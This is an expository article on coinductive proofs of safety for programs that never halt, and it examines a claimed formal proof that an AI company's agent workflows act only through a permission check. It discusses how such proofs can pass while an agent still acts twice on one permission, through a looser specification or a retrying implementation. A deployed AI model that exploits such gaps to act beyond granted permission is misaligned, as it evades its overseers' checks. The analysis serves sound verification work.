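# Coinductive safety proofs for programs and agents that never stop: what is proved and what is assumed

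## What does it mean for a program that never stops to be safe?

Coinduction is a method of mathematical proof for things that may go on without end, such as an infinite list of numbers or the run of a program that never halts. Computer scientists use it to show that a property holds at every step of such a run, although nobody could check the steps one by one. It is used mostly in the theory of programming languages and concurrent systems, but a recent application is in artificial intelligence. In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) argues by coinduction that the AI workflows of one company, Mashin, reach the outside world only through a check, however long they run. To judge that claim, readers need to know what "safe" can mean for a program with no end and what a proof about such a program establishes.

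### Programs with no final result

The early methods for proving programs correct suited programs that finish. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes the two properties that Robert Floyd proved in a 1967 paper. Partial correctness means that if a program started on proper input stops, its output is proper. Termination means that it does stop. For a program that sorts a list, these two properties cover everything a user wants, because together they guarantee that the program eventually returns the sorted list. But in the 1970s Lamport was writing algorithms in which several processes run side by side, and few of these were meant to stop, so he had to generalise both properties.

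Operating systems raise the same difficulty. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) complained that the classical view of correctness left out these programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". An operating system runs to respond to outside inputs, and one that stops on its own has probably crashed. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) call such programs reactive systems. The main job of a reactive system is to maintain an interaction with its surroundings. Most servers are reactive systems, as is the software that controls industrial plants.

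Many AI agents can also run forever. The program around the language model sends the model the latest results, carries out the action the model proposes, and repeats. Nothing in this loop ends it unless somebody sets a limit. Even when an agent does finish, its last message is a poor basis for judging it, because a correct final report does not restore a customer database that the agent deleted along the way.

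So a correctness claim has to be about behaviour. A state is everything about the program at one moment that affects what it can do next, namely the values of its variables and its place in the code. A step takes the program from one state to the next. Lamport (2000), in *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems*, gives the example of a two-instruction program that sets y to 7 and then sets x to x² + y. If it starts with x = −2 and y = 128, the first step leads to x = −2, y = 7, and the second to x = 11, y = 7, where it halts. That sequence of states is one behaviour of the program, and every other pair of starting values gives another. Lamport takes the meaning of a program to be the set of all its possible behaviours. A property is a condition that a single behaviour either meets or fails, and a program has the property if all its behaviours meet it.

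A trace records a behaviour as a sequence of states or, where only interactions with the outside matter, of events. A program that runs forever leaves an infinite trace, but an observer only ever sees a finite beginning of it, called a prefix. Theorists commonly extend finished runs by repeating the last state forever, so that they don't have to treat them as a separate case. Lamport remarks that this is close to what hardware does, since a halt instruction leaves the computer cycling and doing nothing.

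### Safety and liveness

The whole subject rests on a distinction from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property means that something will not happen, and a liveness property means that something must happen. Later writers usually add that the thing ruled out is bad and the thing required is good.

In Lamport's example of safety, a producer process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer process takes them out. The producer must never put a message into a full buffer, and the consumer must never take one from an empty buffer, so the number of messages in the buffer, n, must always satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b. Pnueli's example of liveness is an operating system that eventually grants every request a user program makes.

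Lamport made the notion of safety exact in 1984. A year later Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a slightly different version of it and supplied the missing definition of liveness. Write σ for an infinite execution, σᵢ for its first i states, and P for the set of executions that have the property. Then P is a safety property if the following holds:

> For every σ outside P there is an i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every infinite continuation β.

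If an execution breaks the property, some finite beginning of it already does, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo the violation. This is because "never" applies to each moment separately, so if the claim fails, it fails at a particular moment, which the program reaches after finitely many steps. A log that stops at that moment proves the violation. In the buffer example, the log would end at the state with n = b + 1.

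This finite witness can be arbitrarily long. A server may first violate the property after ten billion requests, so a clean test log of any length does not prove the property.

By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P, so the good thing can still happen however badly the run has gone so far. A user who has waited three days for an answer has no proof that the system will never give one. With a deadline, however, the requirement becomes a safety property. A log showing a longer wait refutes the claim that "the system answers every request within ten seconds". The good thing need not be a single event. Alpern and Schneider mention starvation freedom, under which a process makes progress infinitely often.

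They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Floyd's pair is a simple case, with partial correctness as the safety half and termination as the liveness half. A specification that states only one half can allow behavior its writer didn't want. Manna and Pnueli describe a specification that forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at the same time, where a critical section is a stretch of code that uses some shared resource. A system in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies this specification. Similarly, an AI agent that never acts satisfies the requirement that it never act without permission.

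Liveness and safety need different proofs. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that shrinks as the program approaches the good thing and cannot shrink forever. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The condition 0 ≤ n ≤ b is not enough on its own, because it holds when the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its test for free space, and the producer's next step then breaks it. Lamport's invariant therefore also relates each process's position in its code to the number of messages, which shows that the program never reaches that state.

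### Interaction trees

Sequences of states describe a program from the inside. For a claim about what an agent does to the outside world, it is handier to describe the program by its dealings with that world, and McCann does so. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Trees*, worked out the form of description that he uses, as a library for Coq, now named Rocq, which is a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs). An interaction tree is a possibly infinite tree with three kinds of node:

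- **Ret r**: the program stops and returns the value r.
- **Tau t**: the program takes a silent step, which nobody outside can see, and goes on as the tree t.
- **Vis e k**: the program issues the visible event e, waits for an answer from its environment, and goes on as the tree that k assigns to that answer.

The continuation k is a function from answers to trees, so a Vis node has one branch for every answer the environment could give, however unlikely. A yes-or-no question has two branches, an event that reads a natural number has infinitely many, and an event that prints a number has one, for the acknowledgement. If an agent's event is a call to a language model that returns text, every possible text has a branch, including text that no sensible model would produce, and a theorem about the whole tree has to hold on all of these branches.

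A definition may refer to itself, so a single line can describe an infinitely deep tree. Xia and colleagues give the example of *echo*, which reads a number, prints it and then becomes *echo* again, with no Ret. Their *kill9* reads numbers until it receives a 9 and then returns, so whether it halts depends on the environment. Their *spin* is a Tau that leads back to *spin*, so it runs forever without doing anything observable.

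One run of the program is one path down the tree, on which the environment picks the branch at each Vis node. Xia and colleagues define the traces of a tree as the finite prefixes of such paths, recording each event and its answer. *Spin* has only the empty trace, but any other program also has the empty trace if we stop it before its first event, so we can't tell from that trace alone which of the two happened. This ambiguity matters a great deal for liveness, but not for a safety property of events, because *spin* produces no events and therefore no forbidden ones.

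So far an event such as "read a number" is only a label. A handler is a function that gives each event a meaning by assigning it a small program, made of lower-level events or changes to a modelled memory. The operation *interp* then walks the tree, runs the handler's program in place of each event and passes the result to the continuation. *Choice Trees* (Chappe, He and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect on two short programs. The first sets x to 0 and then to y, while the second just sets x to y. As bare trees they differ, because the first begins by writing x and the second by reading y. Once a handler carries out the reads and writes on a memory, both programs produce the same final memory and differ only in that the first takes three silent steps and the second takes two.

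### An agent that asks, acts and repeats

Consider a very small agent with two kinds of event. *Ask* requests permission and receives yes or no. *Act* does something in the world, such as sending a web request, and receives a result. In the notation of interaction trees the agent is

```
loop = Vis Ask (answer =>
         if answer = yes
         then Vis Act (result => Tau loop)
         else Tau loop)
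```

At the root of the tree stands an Ask with two branches. The branch for "no" has a silent step and below it a complete copy of the same tree. The branch for "yes" leads to an Act, which has one branch for each possible result, and below each of these again come a silent step and a complete copy of the tree. If the environment always answers yes, the trace runs Ask, Act, Ask, Act and so on forever. If it always answers no, the trace is an endless series of Asks. (A real agent would let the result influence its next move. This one throws the result away, which keeps the tree small.)

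The safety property to prove is that the event just before every Act is an Ask with the answer yes, so each permission covers one act. You can see from the tree that *loop* has this property, but the tree is infinitely deep, so the proof cannot work up from the leaves and uses coinduction instead.

Now change the agent so that it asks once and acts twice in each round:

```
faulty = Vis Ask (answer =>
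           if answer = yes
           then Vis Act (result1 =>
                  Vis Act (result2 => Tau faulty))
           else Tau faulty)
```

A witness against *faulty* has three events: Ask with the answer yes, Act, Act. The second Act follows an Act instead of an Ask, and nothing the program does later can undo that. When every answer is no, *faulty* and *loop* produce identical traces, so a tester whose permission system refused every request would never find the fault.

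A looser property requires only that no Act comes before the first yes. Both agents have it. It permits any number of acts after a single yes, which is not what most people mean by asking permission. But the sentence "the agent acts only after getting permission" can describe either property, so a hurried author might write down the looser one instead. The difference matters for McCann's definition, whose rules do not withdraw permission after an effect.

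Someone might also require that the agent eventually act. That is a liveness property, and *loop* lacks it, because on one path every answer is no. Rewriting the agent will not help as long as it respects a refusal, so a proof has to assume something about the environment, for instance that some answer is eventually yes. Xia and colleagues discuss the same need for *kill9*, which runs forever only if the environment never supplies a 9. The safety property of *loop* needs no such assumption, since it holds whatever the answers are.

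A handler can also insert the checks. If an agent issues only Act, the handler can turn each Act into an Ask, followed by the act itself if the answer is yes. The agent's author then cannot forget to ask. McCann's system works this way.

### What a proof assistant checks

In 1977, Lamport distinguished an informal proof, which is rigorous enough to convince an intelligent and sceptical human, from a formal proof, which is detailed enough for a computer to check. A proof assistant such as Rocq does that checking. The user defines the events, the trees and the property, states a theorem about them and constructs a proof, often with some automatic help. Rocq accepts the theorem only if each inference follows the rules of its logic, so it rejects a proof that omits a case or leaves a step unjustified. McCann writes that if a development compiles without errors, then "every theorem is correct".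 That is fair, barring a bug in Rocq and granting any axioms the user has added. But the theorem is about the definitions the user wrote. If these contain the looser of the two permission properties, Rocq will correctly accept a proof that *faulty* has it.

The definitions make up a model, which is separate from the running system. Lamport came to see an algorithm as an abstract description of a computation, which people can implement in many programming languages, rather than as a program. The choice of description affects what can be proved. Pnueli lets whoever writes the model decide whether an instruction such as y := f(y) counts as one step or as two, a read of y and a later write. If two processes each add 1 to y and each addition is one step, y provably goes up by 2. If each addition is two steps, both processes may read the old value before either writes, and y then goes up by only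 1. The proof for the one-step model is still valid, but it is no use to someone whose machine takes two steps.

The agent has the same problem. Suppose Rocq has accepted a proof that *loop* never acts twice on one permission. In the deployed system, however, the code behind Act resends a web request whenever the first attempt times out, so the server may receive two requests for one permission. The proof is still correct, because it is about a model in which each Act is a single event.

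## How does coinduction prove that something holds forever?

A coinductive proof covers an endless run by checking single steps. It defines a set of situations, none of them a violation, and shows that one step from any of them leads only to situations in the same set. A program that starts in the set can therefore never reach a violation, however long it runs. Lamport's invariants work in much the same way. Coinduction generalizes such arguments to trees, pairs of programs and anything else that suitable rules can describe.

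### One rule, two readings

Hur, Neis and colleagues (2013), in *The Power of Parameterization in Coinductive Proof*, start with a small graph in which arrows lead from node a to b, from b to c and d, and from d back to b. Every path through c soon reaches a dead end. A single rule describes the set of nodes that begin an infinite path: a node is in the set if an arrow leads from it to a node in the set.

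We can read the rule as a recipe for building the set. We start with nothing and add a node whenever the rule justifies it from nodes we already have. On this reading the set is empty, because the first node would need an earlier one to justify it.

The other way is to start with all the nodes and repeatedly remove any that the rule cannot justify using the nodes that remain. The dead end goes first, then c. The nodes b and d stay because each justifies the other, and a stays because b justifies it. This leaves a, b and d, which are the nodes that begin an infinite path, so the second reading is the right one for this question.

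Induction uses the first reading and coinduction uses the second. In *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction*, Sangiorgi (2012) explains the difference in terms of layers. Natural numbers and finite lists are built in layers, each from the ones below, and an inductive proof works up through them. Coinduction doesn't need layers, so its objects can be infinite or circular.

Let F be the function that takes a set X and returns everything the rules justify from members of X in one step. In the graph, F(X) contains each node with an arrow into X. F is monotone if X ⊆ Y implies F(X) ⊆ F(Y), which means that adding members to X never removes anything from F(X). Rules of the form "if these things are in the set, so is this one" always give a monotone F. The rule "x is in the set if x is not in the set" gives an F that is not monotone, and no set X satisfies X = F(X) for it.

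A fixed point of F is a set X with X = F(X). It contains everything that the rules justify from its members, and nothing else. A monotone F can have several fixed points. In the graph, the empty set and {a, b, d} are both fixed points. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a least one and a greatest one always exist, usually written μF and νF, and gives a description of each:

- μF is the intersection of all sets X with F(X) ⊆ X, which are the sets closed under the rules.
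- νF is the union of all sets R with R ⊆ F(R), the postfixed points, in which the rules justify every member from other members or from itself.

To prove the second half, let U be the union of all postfixed points. Any x in U lies in some R with R ⊆ F(R), so x is in F(R). Since R ⊆ U and F is monotone, F(R) ⊆ F(U), so x is in F(U). Therefore U ⊆ F(U). Applying F to both sides gives F(U) ⊆ F(F(U)), so F(U) is a postfixed point and U contains it. Hence U = F(U). Any other fixed point is also a postfixed point and lies inside U, so U is the greatest fixed point.

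The coinduction principle follows at once:

> If R ⊆ F(R), then every member of R is in νF.

To prove that something belongs to νF, it is enough to find one postfixed point R that contains it. In the graph, {b, d} is such a set for b. The principle is also complete, meaning that a suitable R exists whenever the claim is true, because νF is itself a postfixed point. Finding an R that people can describe and check may still be hard.

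### The proof for the small agent

The agent *loop* from the previous section is safe if every Act comes immediately after an Ask with the answer yes. The rules must therefore track whether the agent has permission to act. They describe pairs (p, t), where t is a tree and p is *fresh* if the last event was an Ask with the answer yes, and *none* otherwise.

```
(p, Ret r)          is safe
(p, Tau t)          is safe if (p, t) is safe
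(p, Vis Ask k)      is safe if (fresh, k yes) and (none, k no) are safe
(fresh, Vis Act k)  is safe if (none, k r) is safe for every result r
```

A silent step leaves the permission unchanged. The answer to a new question replaces the old permission, so a "no" cancels an earlier "yes" that the agent has not used. An act uses up the permission. Acting without permission is forbidden because there is no rule for (none, Vis Act k).

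Let F(X) be the set of pairs that these rules justify from pairs in X, and let "safe" mean membership in νF. F is monotone, because each rule only ever requires that certain pairs be in X. The tree *loop* has three points, and two of them need names:

```
act  = Vis Act (result => Tau loop)
back = Tau loop
```

The claim is that (none, loop) is safe. Take

R = {(none, loop), (fresh, act), (none, back)}

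and check that the rules justify each pair from pairs in R.

- (none, loop): the tree begins with an Ask. After "yes" it goes on as *act* with a fresh permission, and after "no" as *back* without one. Both (fresh, act) and (none, back) are in R.
- (fresh, act): the tree begins with an Act and the permission is fresh, so the last rule applies. Whatever the result, the agent goes on as *back* with no permission, and (none, back) is in R.
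- (none, back): the tree begins with a silent step and goes on as *loop*, and (none, loop) is in R.

So R ⊆ F(R), and by the coinduction principle *loop* is safe. The three checks cover a tree that is infinitely deep, and also infinitely wide if an act can have infinitely many results.

Because νF = F(νF), each step from a safe pair leads to another safe pair. So if we update the permission at each step of a finite trace of *loop*, every pair we reach is safe. If the trace contained an Act without a fresh "yes", the pair just before it would have the form (none, Vis Act k), and no rule justifies such a pair. So no trace of *loop* contains such an Act. Conversely, the pairs whose traces all obey the property form a postfixed point of F, so they all belong to νF, and the four rules therefore capture the property exactly.

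*Loop* ignores the results of its acts, so R is small. An agent that remembers them has a different tree, agent(h), for each history h, and R must contain (none, agent(h)) for every h. R is then infinite, but the number of checks need not grow, because a proof can treat h as a variable. The hard part is describing the right set. If the agent skips the question whenever its notes show an unused permission, R must also relate the notes to the permission state. Lamport's buffer proof had the same difficulty. A check may fail only because the set is too small. For example, {(none, loop)} fails although *loop* is safe, because the set leaves out (fresh, act).

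No set R works for *faulty*, which acts twice on each permission. Call its two acts *act1* and *act2*. Any R that contains (none, faulty) must contain (fresh, act1), because the environment may answer yes. It must then contain (none, act2), because the first act uses up the permission. But *act2* begins with an Act, and no rule justifies an Act without permission. The pairs we had to add give the counterexample, a "yes" followed by two acts.

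If one word of the Act rule is changed, so that (fresh, k r) must be safe instead of (none, k r), an act no longer uses up the permission. With this change, *faulty* passes by an equally valid coinductive proof with six pairs. This proof shows that the agent's most recent question got the answer yes, however many acts it has performed since.

If we read the four original rules inductively, a tree would belong to μF only if every path through it reached a Ret, because only the Ret rule can start a derivation. The rules would then describe agents that always ask properly and always halt. *Loop* and the silent program *spin* would both fail. Under the coinductive reading, *spin* is safe, which we can prove using the one-element set R = {(none, spin)}.

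### Assuming what is to be proved

The check for (none, back) relied on (none, loop), the pair we set out to prove safe. Such circular reasoning is normally a fallacy, but it is valid here because the proof relies on the pair only after the program has taken a step.

Suppose that some member of R could reach a violation, and choose the member that reaches one in the fewest steps, n. Then n cannot be zero, because the rules justify every member of R and no rule justifies a violation. So the program takes a step to another member of R that is only n − 1 steps from the violation, which contradicts the choice of the first member. If a proof could use its assumption without taking a step, n would not shrink and there would be no contradiction.

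Such a proof for *faulty* assumes that *faulty* is safe and concludes that *faulty* is safe. The mistake is obvious here, but it is harder to see when two people make it together. Suppose one engineer proves that an agent's planner is safe if its executor is safe, and another proves that the executor is safe if the planner is. Both implications can be true when neither part is safe, because a false statement implies anything. Hur and colleagues give a version about equivalent programs. Suppose we want to show that f is equivalent to f′ and g to g′, and we have proved that each equivalence follows from the other. If f is the same program as g, and f′ the same as g′, then both implications are tautologies, and we could "prove" any two programs equivalent.

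Logicians call an assumption guarded if the proof can use it only after a step. A proof assistant that allowed unguarded assumptions would be worthless, because a user could prove that 0 = 1. The user would define a coinductive predicate with just one rule, whose premise is 0 = 1, and prove the predicate by assuming it. Since the predicate can hold only by that rule, the premise would follow.

### How Rocq checks for the step

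Rocq treats proofs as objects, like numbers or lists, and a proof of a coinductive claim may be infinite. For example, a proof that two infinite streams of numbers are equal shows that their first elements are equal, then their second elements, and so on. The user describes this infinite proof with a definition that refers to itself. Rocq therefore checks a circular proof by checking whether its circular definition makes sense.

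The Rocq Prover checks the form of the definition. According to its reference manual, every place where the definition refers to itself must be "protected by at least one constructor, and only by constructors". Constructors are the basic forms from which objects of a type are built, such as Tau and Vis for interaction trees. In proofs, the constructors are the rules, so putting a constructor in front of the self-reference amounts to taking a step.

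The manual's example of an acceptable definition is *from*, where *from n* is the stream that starts with n and continues as *from (n + 1)*. It produces one number before each call to itself. *Library Cpdt.Coinductive*, a chapter of Adam Chlipala's textbook on Coq, gives the simplest unacceptable definition, a stream called *looper* that is defined as *looper*. Rocq rejects it because it never produces a first number. A proof with the same form would assume the statement it was meant to prove.

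The test also rejects harmless definitions. The manual gives *filter*, which goes through a stream and keeps the numbers that have a given property. When a number lacks the property, *filter* calls itself on the rest of the stream without adding anything. If no number has the property, it searches forever and produces nothing, so Rocq rightly refuses it in general. But Rocq also refuses a definition that keeps only the even numbers from 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is safe because the next even number is never more than two places away. A definition only needs to be productive, meaning that each further element arrives after finitely many steps. Guardedness is a condition on the text of the definition that implies productivity, but *Inductive and Coinductive Components of Corecursive Functions in Coq* (2008) stresses that it excludes many useful productive functions.

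Users usually write coinductive proofs in Rocq with a command called *cofix*, which adds the goal itself to the list of assumptions. Rocq runs the guardedness test only when the proof is complete. Hur and colleagues list several practical problems with this arrangement. The screen does not show where the new assumption is safe to use. Rocq's automatic proof search doesn't check guardedness either, so it often uses the assumption too early and appears to finish the goal, and the user learns of the mistake only at the end. The test can also be very slow, because Rocq must first expand the whole proof, which may be huge. In one earlier project, checking a proof took 192 seconds with *cofix* and 40 seconds after Hur and colleagues replaced it with their own command.

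For large developments, the worst fault of such proofs is that they don't combine. If a *cofix* proof passes its assumption to a separately proved lemma, the test fails because it doesn't inspect the lemma's proof and so can't determine whether the lemma takes a step first. Users can let the test inspect that proof, which makes the test even slower, but they still can't tell from the statements of two lemmas whether their proofs will combine.

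The older way to define a coinductive type in Rocq is to list its constructors, as for *from*. According to the manual, this can break the rule that a term keeps its type when Rocq evaluates it. Since version 8.9, the manual has advised users to define a stream by its observations, which are its first element and the rest of the stream.

### Building the set during the proof

The person writing a proof can also use the coinduction principle directly instead of *cofix*, as in the proof for *loop*, but then has to write down the whole set R before starting. That was easy for *loop*, where R had three pairs. Hur and colleagues mention that the set in a proof for CompCertTSO, a verified compiler, has 69 cases, most of them tedious descriptions of intermediate states. If a case is wrong or missing, the person writing the proof may find out only far into it and have to start again.

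Their remedy, parameterized coinduction, lets the set grow while the proof goes on. They replace νF by a function of a set H, which holds the claims that the proof has assumed so far:

G_F(H) = the greatest fixed point of the function that takes X to F(H ∪ X)

Unfolding this definition once gives the equation

G_F(H) = F(H ∪ G_F(H))

A member of G_F(H) is therefore something that the rules justify in one step from assumptions in H or members of G_F(H). In the graph, G_F(H) contains the nodes that begin an infinite path and those from which a path of at least one arrow leads into H. The requirement of at least one arrow is the guard. The node c is not in G_F({c}), because assuming that c is good is not enough to include it, and no path from c returns to it.

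Three rules are enough for a proof:

- **Start:** to show X ⊆ νF, show X ⊆ G_F(∅).
- **Step:** to show X ⊆ G_F(H), show X ⊆ F(H ∪ G_F(H)).
- **Accumulate:** to show X ⊆ G_F(H), show X ⊆ G_F(H ∪ X).

The first two follow directly from the definition. The third needs a proof because it lets us add the goal to our assumptions. Suppose X ⊆ G_F(H ∪ X), and let Y = G_F(H ∪ X). By the equation above, Y = F(H ∪ X ∪ Y). Since X ⊆ Y, H ∪ X ∪ Y = H ∪ Y, and so Y = F(H ∪ Y). This makes Y a fixed point of the function whose greatest fixed point is G_F(H), so X ⊆ Y ⊆ G_F(H).

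The proof for *loop* now runs as follows, where each line follows from the one below it. H stands for {(none, loop)}.

```
             (none, loop) ∈ νF
Start        (none, loop) ∈ G_F(∅)
Accumulate   (none, loop) ∈ G_F(H)
Step         (fresh, act) ∈ H ∪ G_F(H)  and  (none, back) ∈ H ∪ G_F(H)
```

We start with the second of the two remaining goals. The pair (none, back) is not in H, so we must show that it is in G_F(H). A Step reduces this to (none, loop) ∈ H ∪ G_F(H), which is true because (none, loop) is in H. For the other goal, a Step from (fresh, act) reduces it to (none, back) ∈ H ∪ G_F(H), which we have just shown, so the proof is complete. We never wrote down the set R, and H contains only the pair we started from.

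At the third line, the pair (none, loop) is in H, but that does not finish the proof, because the goal is to show that the pair is in G_F(H). The assumption becomes usable only after a Step, which changes the goal to H ∪ G_F(H). This restriction, the guard, is part of the statement to be proved, so Rocq does not have to test the finished proof separately. For *faulty*, the same moves lead after two Steps to the goal (none, act2) ∈ H ∪ G_F(H). The proof correctly fails here, because the pair is not in H and no rule allows a further Step.

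This also solves the problem of the two engineers. Suppose the planner hands over to the executor and the executor hands back. One engineer proves that (none, planner) is in G_F({(none, executor)}), and the other proves the same with the names exchanged. Hur and colleagues show that these two facts together imply that both pairs are in νF. The earlier plain implications were not enough because they did not require either part to take a step before relying on the other.

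Hur and colleagues compared the methods by carrying out one proof in several ways. The proof concerns two programs that read numbers and keep reporting twice the sum so far. The first stores the doubled sum, while the second stores the sum and doubles it before each report. When the user enters zero, both count down to zero and start again. The proof must show that the second program can imitate every step of the first. An explicit set R for this proof has 16 cases.

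| Method | Lines of proof | Seconds to run the proof script | Seconds for Rocq's final check | Separate proofs combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit set R | 74 | 8.5 | 3.5 | no |
| *cofix* | 8 | 7.9 | 14.0 | no |
| G_F, defined for this example | 8 | 8.6 | 5.1 | yes |
| G_F, from a general library | 8 | 11.8 | 4.3 | yes |

This is a single example from 2013, and the times would be different today. But newer hardware would not change the gap in proof length, which comes from having to describe 16 kinds of intermediate state by hand.

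Hur and colleagues turned the idea into a general tool for interactive proofs and released it as a library called paco, but the construction itself is older. Glynn Winskel proposed a closely related one in 1989 for automatically checking whether a given state has some property. His version lets a proof use its assumptions immediately, which did no harm in that application but means that separate proofs don't combine. In 2001, Lawrence Moss published essentially the same construction as Hur and colleagues', in a more abstract setting.

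An "up-to" technique also saves work, by checking R against a larger set R*, obtained from R by some fixed operation. It is sound if R ⊆ F(R*) always implies R ⊆ νF. In the proof for *loop*, let R* contain the pairs of R and the same pairs with a silent step in front. Then R needs only (none, loop) and (fresh, act), since (none, back) is already in R*. Each operation must be proved sound once, and later proofs can then use it freely. Hur and colleagues show how to combine a large class of these techniques with paco.

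Users soon ran into a weakness of paco. After a Step, the assumptions in H are available, but to accumulate a further claim, the user has to return the goal to the form G_F(H), which locks all of H again. Sometimes the only way to unlock it is to repeat part of the proof. *An Equational Theory for Weak Bisimulation via Generalized Parameterized Coinduction* (Zakowski, He and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a generalized version that keeps two sets, one of assumptions that are available now and one of assumptions that the next Step will make available. Accumulate adds only to the second set.

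### Programs that behave alike

Coinduction can also show that one program imitates another, which is how people often prove that code follows its specification. A simulation is a relation R between the states of two programs. If R relates q to s, then for every step q can take, s must have a step with the same event, and R must relate the two new states. This condition again has the form R ⊆ F(R).

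*Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (Correnson and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a small example of a simulation between two machines. The first machine starts in q0, emits an event a, and moves either to q1, where it emits b forever, or to q2, where it emits c forever. The second machine starts in s0, emits a, and moves to s1, where each later event can be either b or c. The set {(q0, s0), (q1, s1), (q2, s1)} is a simulation, so the second machine can produce every trace of the first. The first machine can't produce every trace of the second, because it can't emit a, then b, then c.

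A bisimulation is a relation in which each program can match every step of the other. Two programs are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, and bisimilarity is the greatest fixed point of the matching condition. Two interaction trees are bisimilar when their roots are the same kind of node, with the same event or returned value, and their subtrees are bisimilar for every answer the environment could give.

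This is often too strict, because it counts silent steps. For example, the two short programs of Chappe and colleagues are not bisimilar, although they differ only in their number of silent steps. Weak bisimulation lets a proof skip any finite number of silent steps on either side before matching the next event. Zakowski and colleagues illustrate it with streams of numbers in which τ marks a silent step. The stream 0, 1, end is equivalent to τ, 0, τ, τ, 1, end. The endless stream 0, 1, 2 and so on is equivalent to the same stream with a τ after each number. But an endless stream of only τ's is equivalent to none of these, because skipping a finite number of τ's never reaches an event.

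To allow only finitely many skips, the definition treats skipping inductively and matching coinductively. If skipping a silent step on one side alone unlocked an assumption, we could prove *spin* equivalent to any program t. We would assume that they are equivalent, then skip the silent step at the start of *spin*. The rest of *spin* is *spin* again, so the remaining goal would be what we assumed. In the system of Zakowski and colleagues, matching an event on both sides unlocks assumptions, but skipping a τ on one side only simplifies the goal.

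We can ignore silent steps in this way when proving a safety property of events, because weakly bisimilar programs have the same traces. If one never acts without fresh permission, neither does the other. The safety proof therefore still applies if an engineer replaces an agent's code with a weakly bisimilar version that takes a different number of internal steps, though a proof that the agent answers within a given number of steps would not.

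### Origins and present use

*On the origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2009) traces independent discoveries of bisimulation in computer science, modal logic and set theory. In computer science, Robin Milner published a definition of simulation between programs in 1971. The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) quotes Sangiorgi, Milner's former doctoral student, as saying that Milner's work in the 1970s brought "decisive progress" towards bisimulation. Milner's 1980 book on communicating processes defined their equivalence inductively, in stages, each covering one more step than the last. David Park read the book while living in Milner's house, and Milner's recollection of him coming down to breakfast with his thoughts on it appears in Alcatel-Lucent's memorial slides, *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (2011). Park's version, published in 1981, replaced the stages with a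 greatest fixed point. Alfred Tarski had published the general form of the fixed-point theorem in 1955.

Researchers still use and extend parameterized coinduction, the 2013 method. Correnson and Finkbeiner used it to build a Coq framework for proving properties that compare several runs of a program, such as the requirement that an observer cannot tell whether secret inputs have been replaced with dummy values. Proving such a property requires constructing, for every run, a second run that relates to it in the required way. The second run may have to react to the first indefinitely, so it is difficult to specify in advance. Parameterized coinduction lets the person writing the proof choose the second run's steps as the proof proceeds.

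A more recent example comes from processor security. Programs can leak secrets through traces they leave in a processor's caches, and a hardware-software contract is a simplified description of what a given processor may leak. In *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs*, Correnson, Zeng and Hofmann (2026) prove in Rocq that a processor model keeps to its contract. They must show that if two runs look the same under the contract, they also look the same on the hardware, so they have to follow four executions at once. Induction on the length of the runs does not work, because some runs may never end, and one step of the contract can correspond to several steps of the hardware. They therefore build one relation among the four states during the proof, using induction to let one side catch up with the other and coinduction to carry on from there. An earlier proof on paper, for a simple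 processor, took 25 dense pages. With their system, Correnson and colleagues verified two standard contracts, one for processors that guess the outcome of branches and one for processors that execute instructions out of order, both on simple hardware models.

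## Does a claim about every program need coinduction?

McCann justifies using coinduction by saying that ordinary induction proves properties of finite structures, but programs run forever. This justification matters because he makes a totality claim, which covers every program in the language, including those nobody has written yet. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026), a companion paper, lists "coinductive safety over infinite behaviors" among the features that distinguish Mashin from ordinary sandboxes. McCann is right that the definition of safety has to allow for endless runs, but it doesn't follow that the proof has to be coinductive.

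### What a least fixed point leaves out

The four permission rules for *loop* define two different predicates, depending on which fixed point we take. *Coinductive big-step operational semantics* (Leroy and Grall, 2008) explains the difference through derivations, which are trees in which a rule justifies each statement from the statements above it. The least fixed point μF contains the conclusions of well-founded derivations, which have no infinite branch. The greatest fixed point νF contains the conclusions of all derivations, including infinite ones.

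The tree of endless silent steps, *spin*, belongs to νF but not to μF. Its only derivation repeats the rule for silent steps forever. To prove that it has no well-founded derivation, let X be the set of all pairs whose tree is not *spin*. X is closed under the rules because any rule that concludes (p, *spin*) needs a premise outside X. μF is the intersection of all closed sets, so it is a subset of X and does not contain (p, *spin*).

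If "safe" meant membership in μF, the claim that every program is safe would be false, because *Spin*, which never does anything, would be a counterexample. *Spin* fails only because it never halts, and halting is a liveness property, unrelated to what a program is permitted to do.

A least fixed point would reject far more programs in McCann's system. There, a refused request sends the program into *spin*. Every request starts with checks, and the safety rule for a check requires the program to be safe after either answer. Under a least fixed point the "no" branch would fail, and so would every program that makes a request. Only programs that finish without requesting anything would pass. Under the greatest fixed point, *spin* followed by any further program is safe, which *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) states as a theorem. The further program may contain any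 effect, because the run never reaches it.

Under partial correctness, a program that diverges (runs forever) still counts as correct because it will never return an incorrect result, as *Inductive and Coinductive Predicate Liftings for Effectful Programs* (2021) puts it.

### Programs that have no result

Programming-language theorists met the same difficulty in big-step semantics, which defines a language by rules that relate a program directly to its final result. Leroy and Grall study a small language with numbers, functions and applications of one term to another. In its main rule, the application *a b* has the result *v* if *a* evaluates to a function, *b* evaluates to a value, and the function's body, with that value filled in for its parameter, evaluates to *v*.

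Let δ be the function that applies its argument to itself, and let ω be δ δ. Evaluating ω leads back to ω, so the evaluation rule gives ω a result only if ω already has one. On the usual inductive reading, ω therefore has no result. The expression 0 0, which mistakenly uses the number 0 as a function, also has no result. A type system is supposed to exclude mistakes like 0 0 before the program runs, and the natural way to state this guarantee is "every well-typed program has a result". That statement is false if the type system allows endless programs, because they have no result even though they make no such mistake.

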